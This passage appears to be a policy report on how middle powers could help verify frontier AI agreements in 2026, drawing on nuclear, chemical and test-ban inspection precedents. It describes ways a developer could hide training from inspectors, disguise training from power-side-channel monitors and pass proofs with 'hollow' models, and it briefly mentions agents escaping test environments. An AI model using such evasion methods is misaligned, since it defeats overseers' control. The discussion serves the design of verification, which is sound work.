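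China chaired APEC in 2026, and observers expected it to push for AI regulation there. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, told reporters that members had held in-depth talks on AI and reached a consensus (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). On AI, however, the leaders' 23-point document only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. APEC cannot make binding decisions, but it could have asked its 21 members to prepare joint tests or name contacts for incidents.

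### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is more clearly about safety than the G7 proposal. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports.

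The Accord is also good evidence that leadership from Washington can persuade companies to join. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it but did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later, while Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. A shared operation that could not examine Google's models would miss a large part of the frontier.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

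| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

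The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, but cannot report whether it meets the standards until they exist. The standards are also internal, so each company may define a serious failure differently. If the government gave all the auditors the same minimum test, their findings would be easier to compare. The network of institutes already has experience designing such tests.

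Trump calls the arrangement "self-policing" and says the companies understand that they have to do it (CNN, 2026). Supporters think this light approach balances safety with rapid development. It could work reasonably well for dangers that also hurt the company, such as an agent that breaks into a customer's network and drives customers away. It is less convincing when a company could gain by releasing a model before its rivals, because the company hires the auditor and its own board reviews compliance.

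Middle powers have no obligations under the Accord and receive no reports from it. Smaller companies outside it might work as auditors, although it is unclear whether foreign firms would be eligible. At the December meeting, the officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks and governments around the world depend on cryptography, but they received this reassurance through a press statement and had no chance to question the companies that made the discoveries.

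### Supply chains under Pax Silica

The United States asks middle powers for substantial contributions through Pax Silica, its initiative on the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with the United States. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the signatories want to protect the technologies and infrastructure needed to develop advanced AI, including energy, transport, logistics and digital platforms, and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers.

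A country could contribute chip components, energy, ports or a secure place for data centres. In return, it could expect more reliable supplies and a place in working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Companies that make components or run infrastructure might win business, but the declaration has no reported role for independent model testers. "Security" here mostly means keeping factories running and technology out of the wrong hands, which would not by itself prevent a model from escaping its test environment.

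Britain, India and Japan signed this declaration, though they had not joined the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models in September. A promise of secure supplies probably appealed to them more than a request for new rules, though each may have had its own reasons. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both, so joining a US-led group does not prevent a country from asking for stronger oversight.

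However, membership may give China another reason to doubt Australia's neutrality as a verifier. The Netherlands was expected to sign a week after the others, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Joining a US-led partnership would make it harder for the Netherlands to use its chip-making machines as leverage against the United States.

### Staying ahead as the priority

The US government openly puts leadership in AI first. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate the federal government's work, and said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the world". The force's heads include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. CNN reports that Trump considers outpacing China and preserving AI's economic gains more important than addressing public concerns about the technology.

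Supporters can answer that staying ahead itself improves safety. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half. If he is right, American companies could also spend a few extra months testing each model and still release it first.

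But Trump ruled that out in the same conversation. He said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, when asked about cooperation with China, replied "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead makes it easier to be careful, but partners have no assurance that Washington will use its lead that way.

The priority also affects countries that have joined nothing. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Data centre operators in middle powers may turn away Chinese customers to comply with the American rules. They could also use their customer checks to look for dangerous training runs, but the rules are meant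 to slow a competitor, so a safe Chinese project would lose access too.

### What partners could ask for

None of this lets middle powers bypass the leaders. BetaKit observes that the United States can halt the release of a model, and Washington did so with Anthropic days before the Ottawa meeting. No arrangement among middle powers has comparable power.

Supporters are right that an operation covering the most advanced models needs the leading states and companies to participate. For American models, that includes the US government, which can overrule a company. Companies can still sometimes cooperate without their government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did by signing the Paris Call.

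The frontier states and companies can lead without setting all the terms. Middle powers could ask Washington to keep access open for their testing institutes, or at least to give notice before closing it. They could also ask for the auditors' findings under the Accord, with trade secrets removed, and for a copy of any incident alert that concerns their networks. The United States would give up much less by granting these requests than by pausing development, and it would not have to share anything with China.

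Pax Silica gives some of them a chance to make such requests, because the United States wants their help with supplies. Japan and South Korea could offer long-term cooperation on chip production in return for guaranteed access for their testers, which would be far less risky than threatening an embargo. The declaration's working group on security would be a natural place to start. Kenya and Canada, which belong to the network of institutes but were not among the declaration's first signatories, would need someone else to raise the matter for them.

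## Inspectors on loan: trust, secrecy and access

American frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, but they choose these employees, can monitor what they copy and can dismiss them. An inspector lent by Australia or Kenya would work in the same offices but report to someone outside the company. The company may worry that its methods will reach a competitor, and the US government may worry that they will reach a foreign intelligence service.

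All four views of shared operations face this problem because each eventually requires somebody to let outsiders near a model or a data centre. No multinational team appears to have inspected a frontier developer yet, so the best evidence comes from nuclear and chemical inspections, from Iraq in the 1990s, and from what happened to foreign users of two AI models in June 2026.

### How the nuclear agency chooses its inspectors

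The IAEA did not settle where its inspectors should come from until 1961, when its board decided they would be agency staff. The director general would recommend applicants to the board and appoint those it approved. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), an IAEA memorandum to member states, sets out the decision and the rules for sending inspectors abroad.

The agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends there. The director general proposes the inspector in writing, giving the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can also object at any later time, and the memorandum does not require it to give a reason. If it objects, the director general must propose somebody else. He can refer repeated refusals to the board if he thinks they would impede inspections.

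The 1961 rules bind a state only once it has accepted them in an agreement. The IAEA's model agreement for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires the state's consent to each inspector. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, describes inspectors as "approved by the inspected".

The host has other protections. Under the 1961 rules it gets at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, including the inspectors' names, and its officials may accompany them as long as they do not cause delays. The model agreement forbids the agency to pass what it learns to other states. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. An AI developer could likewise ask inspectors to study its training code on its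 own premises.

The right to refuse individual inspectors probably makes governments more willing to accept inspections, but it can also seriously weaken those inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

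An AI inspectorate would be even more vulnerable to this tactic, because so few people outside the developers understand frontier training. A host could accept every inspector who counts chips, refuse the handful who can read training code, and still claim to be cooperating. An agreement could limit refusals per year, or require the host to approve a large pool of specialists before the first inspection. The host would lose some control, but it could still keep out a person it seriously suspected.

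Inspectors may also be allowed into a country but kept out of its key sites. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that the interim peace accord between the United States and Iran lets inspectors into Iran, although Tehran had indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. An AI agreement would need to list the sites, or at least the kinds of site, that inspectors may enter.

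The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but governments also lend it specialists, known as cost-free experts, and cover their costs. More than twenty states and the European Commission also run support programmes, which pay for research, training, equipment and laboratory analysis. Most cost-free experts develop techniques or analyse data rather than carry out inspections. A middle power could lend people to an AI inspectorate in the same way. A Canadian engineer who improves log-checking software at headquarters needs much less trust from China than one who enters a Chinese data centre.

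### What went wrong in Iraq

The United Nations relied much more heavily on borrowed staff in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had to start within weeks and had no inspectors of its own, so governments lent it weapons experts and mostly went on paying them. These experts knew the weapons from their own work and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

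Iraq hid weapons and documents, so UNSCOM also needed secret information. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it. From 1996, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence, some of its staff secretly intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was moving material before inspectors arrived. By then it was hard to separate UNSCOM's work from that of those governments.

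In January 1999, US officials acknowledged to American newspapers that intelligence officers had worked under cover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that US technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge, according to the newspaper.

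It is therefore well established that American intelligence used UNSCOM, but what UNSCOM's leaders knew and what Washington did with the information are still disputed. Richard Butler, then head of UNSCOM, denied letting any government use it for its own spying. US officials said the interceptions had served the search for weapons. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, accused Washington of taking over the operation for its own purposes. It is also unclear how much the information helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned.

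For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often to keep them away from things it was hiding. The disclosures made those accusations look much more reasonable, and other governments found it harder to defend UNSCOM.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments could still suggest candidates, but the staff now had UN contracts and were paid by the UN, out of Iraq's oil revenue, instead of by their governments. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence about where to look but get no private reports in return. UNMOVIC also trained people who stayed in their ordinary jobs until it needed them. This arrangement would suit AI engineers who do not want to leave research for several years.

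A UN contract removes one conflict of interest, because the inspector's salary and promotion no longer depend on a government. The contract cannot rule out secret loyalties, and it would not have exposed the equipment hidden in the camera relays. A shared AI operation that accepted donated monitoring equipment would need engineers from several countries to take apart samples of it and examine the software, whoever employed the inspectors.

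UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and later searches found no stockpiles either. Better employment rules had made the inspectors more independent, but a powerful government could still reject their findings.

### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state cannot turn the team away, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see inside, an arrangement called managed access.

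The convention lists measures a host may propose, including removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment and displays, and logging off computers. The host may also propose limiting sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn the full recipe of a commercial product. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may propose admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden object is unrelated to a violation.

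The convention also handles refusals better than the nuclear rules do. A state can reject a proposed inspector in advance, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove an approved inspector from the team. A similar rule would stop an AI developer's government from waiting until the morning of a visit to exclude the only inspector who understands training code.

No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so governments have tested managed access at chemical sites mainly in exercises. The method is well developed, but inspectors have little experience of using it with a host determined to cheat.

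One of the measures, logging off computers, also fits AI badly. At a chemical plant, inspectors can often do without the computers because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. At an AI developer, the computers hold nearly all the evidence, so a host that could log them off would leave inspectors with little to examine. An AI agreement would have to specify which records stay open and allow the host to hide the rest.

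### What an inspector needs to see at an AI developer

How much access inspectors need depends on the claim they are checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to verify rules on models, data and code while protecting company secrets, state secrets and personal data. That aim is useful because demanding "full access" for every claim would frighten developers and often give inspectors more information than they could use.

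The table gives a rough division for five claims a developer might make.

| Developer's claim | What the inspector needs | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded the agreed size | A complete list of chips, records of their use, and a sample of jobs to check | Weights and most code, if a sealed computer does the checking |
| The model in use is the one evaluators tested | Digital fingerprints of both sets of weights and of the safeguards | The weights, training code and training data |
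| The model gives little help with a dangerous task | Use of the model with its safeguards off, and complete test results | The weights and training code |
| The developer did not use a banned training method | Training code, data records and earlier versions of the model | Unrelated projects and customer data |
| An escaped agent is no longer running | Logs of its actions, accounts and network connections | The weights and the names of unaffected customers |

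Checking that two models are the same requires the least disclosure. A computer can turn a file of weights into a short string of characters, called a hash, that will almost certainly change if any number in the file changes. The inspector watches the developer compute the hash of the model that the evaluators tested and later compares it with the hash of the model customers use. A match shows that the files are identical without revealing any weights. The inspector must also check that the servers use that file and that the developer has not changed the safeguards around it.

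When evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, the developer wants to hide how it built the model, and the evaluators may want to hide their questions so that the developer can't train the model to answer them harmlessly. The answers can also be dangerous. If the model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, only a few specialists should read the explanation, and the rest of the team might see only the score. An engineer lent by a middle power could then confirm that the test followed the agreed procedure without reading the explanation.

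Inspectors could not check a developer's other activities just by using its public model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that such checks would miss large non-public deployments, such as an operation that carries out cyber attacks. Governments may also want to know why a model is easy to misuse. The developer's safeguards may have been too weak from the start, or someone may have removed them through further training. The model's answers could look the same in both cases, so an inspector would need records of how the developer trained it.

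That makes a ban on particular training methods the hardest claim to check discreetly. The method is in the code, which is one of the things a competitor would most like to have. A developer could keep the code on a computer without an internet connection and let two inspectors read it in a guarded room, without phones or storage devices. But a skilled engineer could still remember the ideas in it. The inspectors' trustworthiness therefore matters more here than anywhere else in the inspection, and the developer might reasonably ask them not to work for a competitor for some time afterwards.

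Inspectors checking a limit on the size of training runs could keep much of a data centre's work secret by examining a random sample of its jobs. Suppose a data centre ran 1,000 jobs in a month and 20 of them belonged to a forbidden training run. If inspectors picked 100 jobs at random, they would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the developer had put the whole forbidden run into a single job, their chance would be only 10%. The inspectors should therefore examine every very large job and pick at random among the smaller ones. They would also have to check the list of jobs against the chips' power use or other records, because a dishonest developer would leave the forbidden job off the list.

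Some commitments would require more than occasional visits. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is difficult to verify claims about every use of a model because inspectors would first need to know where all the copies are. The most promising approach the paper identifies is to keep the weights in a few monitored locations, secured even against the developer's own staff. This would be expensive for the developer, but it would also protect the weights from ordinary thieves.

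The paper also recommends building AI data centres separately from other data centres and from sensitive military installations. Inspectors would then see less that is unrelated to the agreement. Canada and other host states could apply this advice when they approve new sites, before any treaty exists. Separating AI work from other work would be much harder in a building that already serves banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

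The IAEA's model agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty permits, such as fuelling a submarine. The state tells the agency how much material it has withdrawn but does not have to reveal classified details. An AI agreement could similarly let a government withdraw a declared number of chips for military work. However, the government could use those chips to train a forbidden model out of inspectors' sight, then copy the model to any other computer. The exemption would have to be small enough that the withdrawn chips could not train such a model in a useful time.

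### The suspension of June 2026

Even a carefully designed inspection needs the host government to give foreigners access to the model. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could block such access when its order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

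A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards prompted a US order under export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Export controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States may count as a "deemed export" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Lawyers can still argue about whether merely using a model on a company's servers should fall under this rule, but Anthropic complied without waiting for them to settle it.

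The government first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, when it allowed a list of US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and extended this to Anthropic's foreign employees. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and that Anthropic planned to restore access from the next day. The general public therefore had no access to Fable 5 for the whole period, while some approved organisations could return sooner to Mythos 5, which had only a limited release.

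If a team of ten inspectors, two of them American, had been working at Anthropic that evening, the other eight would have had to stop using the models because the order as written covered all foreign nationals. Working for the UN, coming from a friendly country or being inside the United States would not have exempted them. If the team had relied on ordinary customer accounts, the two Americans would have lost access as well.

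The government was not trying to block an inspection, and it might have exempted inspectors if an agreement had protected them. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees within two weeks, but an exemption after two weeks is of little use to investigators who need to examine an agent's logs before the developer deletes or changes them.

*Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a person familiar with early discussions of a US executive order on AI, who said officials had considered banning foreign nationals from working on such models. The idea never reached a draft. If a government did ban companies from employing foreign nationals on these models, it would be very hard to persuade that government to admit a foreign inspector.

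The June order came quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other government departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department could therefore promise an international inspectorate access and the Commerce Department could interrupt that access on the same day. Any agreement on inspections would have to bind both departments.

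In its exemption of 26 June, the US government named organisations and extended permission to their foreign employees, so it did not have to approve each person's access separately. It could put an international inspectorate on the same kind of list before inspections began. Under the 1961 nuclear rules, a state that accepts an inspector must grant any necessary visa as quickly as possible. An AI agreement could require governments to grant export licences just as quickly, and to give notice and a reason before withdrawing one.

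Managed access could also reduce the legal problem. An inspector who sees only whether two hashes match learns almost nothing about how the model works, so the government has less reason to treat the visit as an export. But inspectors who test the model for dangerous abilities would still need a licence under the reasoning of the June order.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a different reason for the dispute over British access in September. A US official said Washington wanted to test new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the UK institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had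 not lost access to every new American model.

A concern about who tests a model first is easier to address than a ban based on nationality. The United States could test each model for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, before foreign inspectors received it. Washington dropped its request in October, but with a written rule, partners would not have to win the same argument again for the next model.

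### How many inspectors a mission would need

Trust also depends on numbers, because a small inspectorate can lose much of its expertise through a few refusals. As an assumption for working out the size, take a mission that covers 60 sites and visits each once a month. Each visit requires four inspectors for five days:

60 sites × 12 visits × 4 inspectors × 5 days = 14,400 person-days a year.

If each inspector can spend 110 days a year in the field, and spends the rest on travel, training, reports and leave, the mission needs about 131 inspectors. No government has proposed this exact plan, and the estimate changes considerably with the assumptions. Inspector numbers below are rounded up.

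| Plan | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sites, monthly visits, four people for five days | 14,400 | 131 |
| The same, but one visit every three months | 4,800 | 44 |
| The same as the first plan, but teams of two | 7,200 | 66 |
| The same as the first plan, but visits of two days | 5,760 | 53 |

The first plan comes to 720 visits in a year. UNMOVIC, with about 100 inspectors in Iraq, completed more than 700 inspections in less than four months. The workloads are not equal, because UNMOVIC's inspectors lived in the country and many of their visits lasted only a day. Still, a mission of this size is well within what international organisations have managed before.

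National AI institutes would find it much harder to supply the people. The UK institute, among the largest, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, so it could not fill 131 posts even if it stopped all its own work. If the international network's nine non-US members shared the posts equally, each would provide about fifteen inspectors. The UK could probably spare fifteen with some effort, but Kenya would have to recruit most of its share from outside its institute, and somebody else would probably have to pay them.

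Paying 131 people the $80,000 to $130,000 that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn would cost between $10.5 million and $17 million a year, about as much as the entire $15 million budget of the main US government testing centre. Senior frontier engineers may earn $500,000 or more, and at $500,000 each the same number of people would cost $65.5 million a year. The mission could limit the cost by paying the higher salaries only to the people who examine code and models, and hiring data-centre technicians for the rest of the work.

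The 131 inspectors do not include managers, interpreters, lawyers or the analysts who study records between visits. False alarms would add work. Nuclear Policy 101 cites an IAEA guideline that sets the false alarm rate at 5%. If each of the 720 visits ended in one test with that rate, the mission would have about 36 false alarms a year even if every developer were honest. Resolving each one with a second visit of the same length would take another 720 person-days in total, or six to seven more inspectors.

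Refusals could cause a larger shortage. Suppose 45 of the 60 sites are in the United States. Visiting them would take 10,800 person-days, or the work of about 98 inspectors. If the US government rejected a third of the mission's 131 inspectors, the same share of the core group that Iran removed in 2023, only 87 could work there. That would be 11 too few, even though the mission had hired enough people overall.

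Short loans would make this worse. If governments lent inspectors for two years each, about 65 people would leave annually, and the mission would have to train their replacements and get every host to approve them. Longer contracts would help, but the best engineers might not want to stay away from research that long. UNMOVIC's method of training people in advance and calling on them when needed would probably work better for the few specialists in AI training code, with permanent staff doing the routine visits.

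The mission could also leave more of the daily work to governments. Under the IAEA's model agreement, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency checks them with independent measurements. National AI institutes could keep similar accounts of chips and large training runs, and an international team could visit every three months to check them. With remote sensors monitoring the sites between visits, 44 inspectors might be enough. The US and Chinese governments would have to give their institutes the power to demand those records from companies. The international team would need the right to check the original logs as well as the institutes' summaries.

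## Monitoring equipment and data centres: what contributed resources could detect

Forty-four inspectors could cover sixty sites only if instruments recorded what happened between their visits. Middle powers could pay for these instruments and install them in their own data centres. But most frontier training takes place in the United States and China, so equipment in Australia or Norway might never record anything important.

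The nuclear test ban is a good precedent for supporters of shared monitoring. Countries without nuclear weapons host most of its monitoring stations, and the network has repeatedly detected another country's tests. The comparison is limited because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while computers produce no such seismic signal.

### The test ban's monitoring stations

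When complete, the International Monitoring System will have 321 stations of four types and 16 laboratories, spread across 89 countries, according to *The International Monitoring System*, a web page by the treaty organisation CTBTO. About 90% of these facilities are already working.

| Type | Number planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
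| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 can also detect noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the world's oceans because water carries sound well. The seismic stations mostly record earthquakes. They can show that something exploded, but usually only radioactive material proves that the explosion was nuclear.

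Under the treaty, the host state owns and operates each station to the organisation's standards. The organisation pays to build and run most stations from its members' contributions. For the auxiliary seismic stations, many of which countries had already built to study earthquakes, it pays only for upgrades and sending data, and the host pays for the rest. Because the treaty is not yet in force, local institutions run the certified stations provisionally, as Boğaziçi University's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Organisation* explains.

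The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes them and shares them with member states (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet*, 2017). If something looks like a nuclear explosion, members analyse the data in their own national centres, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. The organisation does not rule on whether a state has broken the treaty. A small country therefore gets the same station readings as the United States and can draw its own conclusions.

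Australia's 21 facilities are 20 stations and a laboratory. Geoscience Australia and the Australian National University operate the thirteen stations that detect waves in the ground, sea and air, and the national radiation protection agency runs the seven radionuclide stations. DFAT's *Output 1.6* gives a one-year average performance of 99.7% for the first group and 98.4% for the second. The stations' location matters as much as their reliability because they cover parts of the Indian and Southern Oceans and Antarctica where few other countries could host a station, as the Lowy Institute points out.

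A host country doesn't always run the monitoring equipment on its territory. The US Air Force operates the seismic station at Alice Springs, which had a staff of five in 2016. Australia is allowed to place its own people there but in practice does not, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Joint Geological and Geophysical Research Station*. The readings go to Florida, Geoscience Australia and Vienna at almost the same time. This arrangement works because analysts in Vienna can compare the readings with those from dozens of other stations. Readings from a single American-run sensor in an Australian data centre couldn't be checked this way, and China would probably treat it as an American sensor.

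The system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. According to Law in Action's *Sniffing the Earth for Nuclear Exposions*, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the treaty organisation, said that Australia's seismic stations had clearly picked up every one. The radioactive evidence was less consistent. A station in Canada detected xenon that fitted the 2006 test about two weeks later, and a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test.

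This is an impressive record, although North Korea announced its tests and was not trying to hide them. A much smaller explosion in a cavity built to muffle the shock would be harder to detect.

### What is visible from outside a data centre

A training run also has physical effects, since it uses a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the level at which a former US executive order required a report. It uses 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

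100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run would need about 140 megawatts. That assumption looks reasonable for the Nvidia H100, a common chip. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a maximum of about 8.4 kilowatts for a computer with eight H100s, or 1.05 kilowatts per chip. The remaining 0.35 kilowatts allows for cooling, networking and losses in the power supply.

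The electricity company would almost certainly notice a new customer drawing 140 megawatts for five months, and satellite images would show the building, its substation and its cooling equipment. But a data centre of the same size used only to answer customers' questions would look much the same. The developer could also spread the training run over ten sites of 14 megawatts each, if the links between them were fast enough, or use 20,000 chips for about two years.

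Better algorithms would shrink the run further. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, the developer could get the same result a year later in about 48 days.

Remote observation can help inspectors decide which sites to inspect, but it seldom shows what is happening inside them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that work remotely, those that need inspectors on site, and those that depend on rules for the hardware. A verifier will usually need the second or third kind to learn what a large data centre is doing. Sensors have to be placed in the building or its supply chain, so a middle power's geography helps much less than it does in detecting nuclear tests.

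### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the available methods into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation over AI risks, published the paper on 24 November. They turn a broad goal into a concrete, checkable claim before choosing a method. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

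Oversight relies on people and institutions, such as auditors, inspectors and protected whistleblowers. It is the most mature approach because governments already use it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, cites laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China under which oversight bodies conduct audits. These measures depend partly on developers' reports about themselves, which the brief does not treat as a substitute for external checks. Auditors also have trouble finding projects that nobody has told them about.

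Proof-based methods use mathematics to show that a particular computation took place. Dong, a Tsinghua University expert, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove this to an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also proposes that AI systems keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

The underlying cryptography is well established, but its use on frontier models is not. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) review several schemes in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They find that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and that an operator can easily pass some proofs of a model's answers with a "hollow" model. A proof that one job ran also does not show that no other job did. An operator can therefore show its declared work much more easily than the absence of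 undeclared work, which *Verification for International AI Governance* treats as one of the main difficulties.

Infrastructure-based methods monitor the chips, cables and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, which include features built into chips, monitors attached to them and information from staff. Nobody has yet built many of these or seriously tested them against attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly optimistic and says that purpose-built monitors, combined with a data centre that both sides have verified, are possible within a few years.

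In September, President Trump's adviser David Sacks told Fox News that, with China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). The incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up later that month has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Sacks is roughly right about verification with today's equipment, but that isn't a reason to expect the same in five years.

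An agreement would be possible without better monitoring tools, but much more expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Better tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers. I find this the most persuasive argument for working on the equipment early, because a government is more likely to accept a limit on training if its companies can keep selling AI.

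### Recognising training from electricity use

Power monitoring has had the most promising recent results of the infrastructure methods. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe belongs to the verifier and does not use the chip's own sensors, so the operator cannot simply report false readings.

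The researchers recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second traces. The main set of 930 traces covered 17 language models whose weights anyone can download, and 25 other states of the chip, including idling. They recorded each model answering prompts and undergoing three kinds of training. A classifier then labelled each trace as AI work or not, and labelled the AI work as either training a model or using one.

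The classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not seen. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and gives the three classes equal weight, was 0.955. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less current during the optimiser update, when it changes the model's weights at the end of each training step. The current drops because the chip is waiting for memory.

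Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use: breaking the update into pieces, slowing the chip down, mixing in decoy prompts, and training only a small add-on to the model while the chip mostly answered prompts. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught each of the first three at least 99% of the time, but caught the add-on method only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69%.

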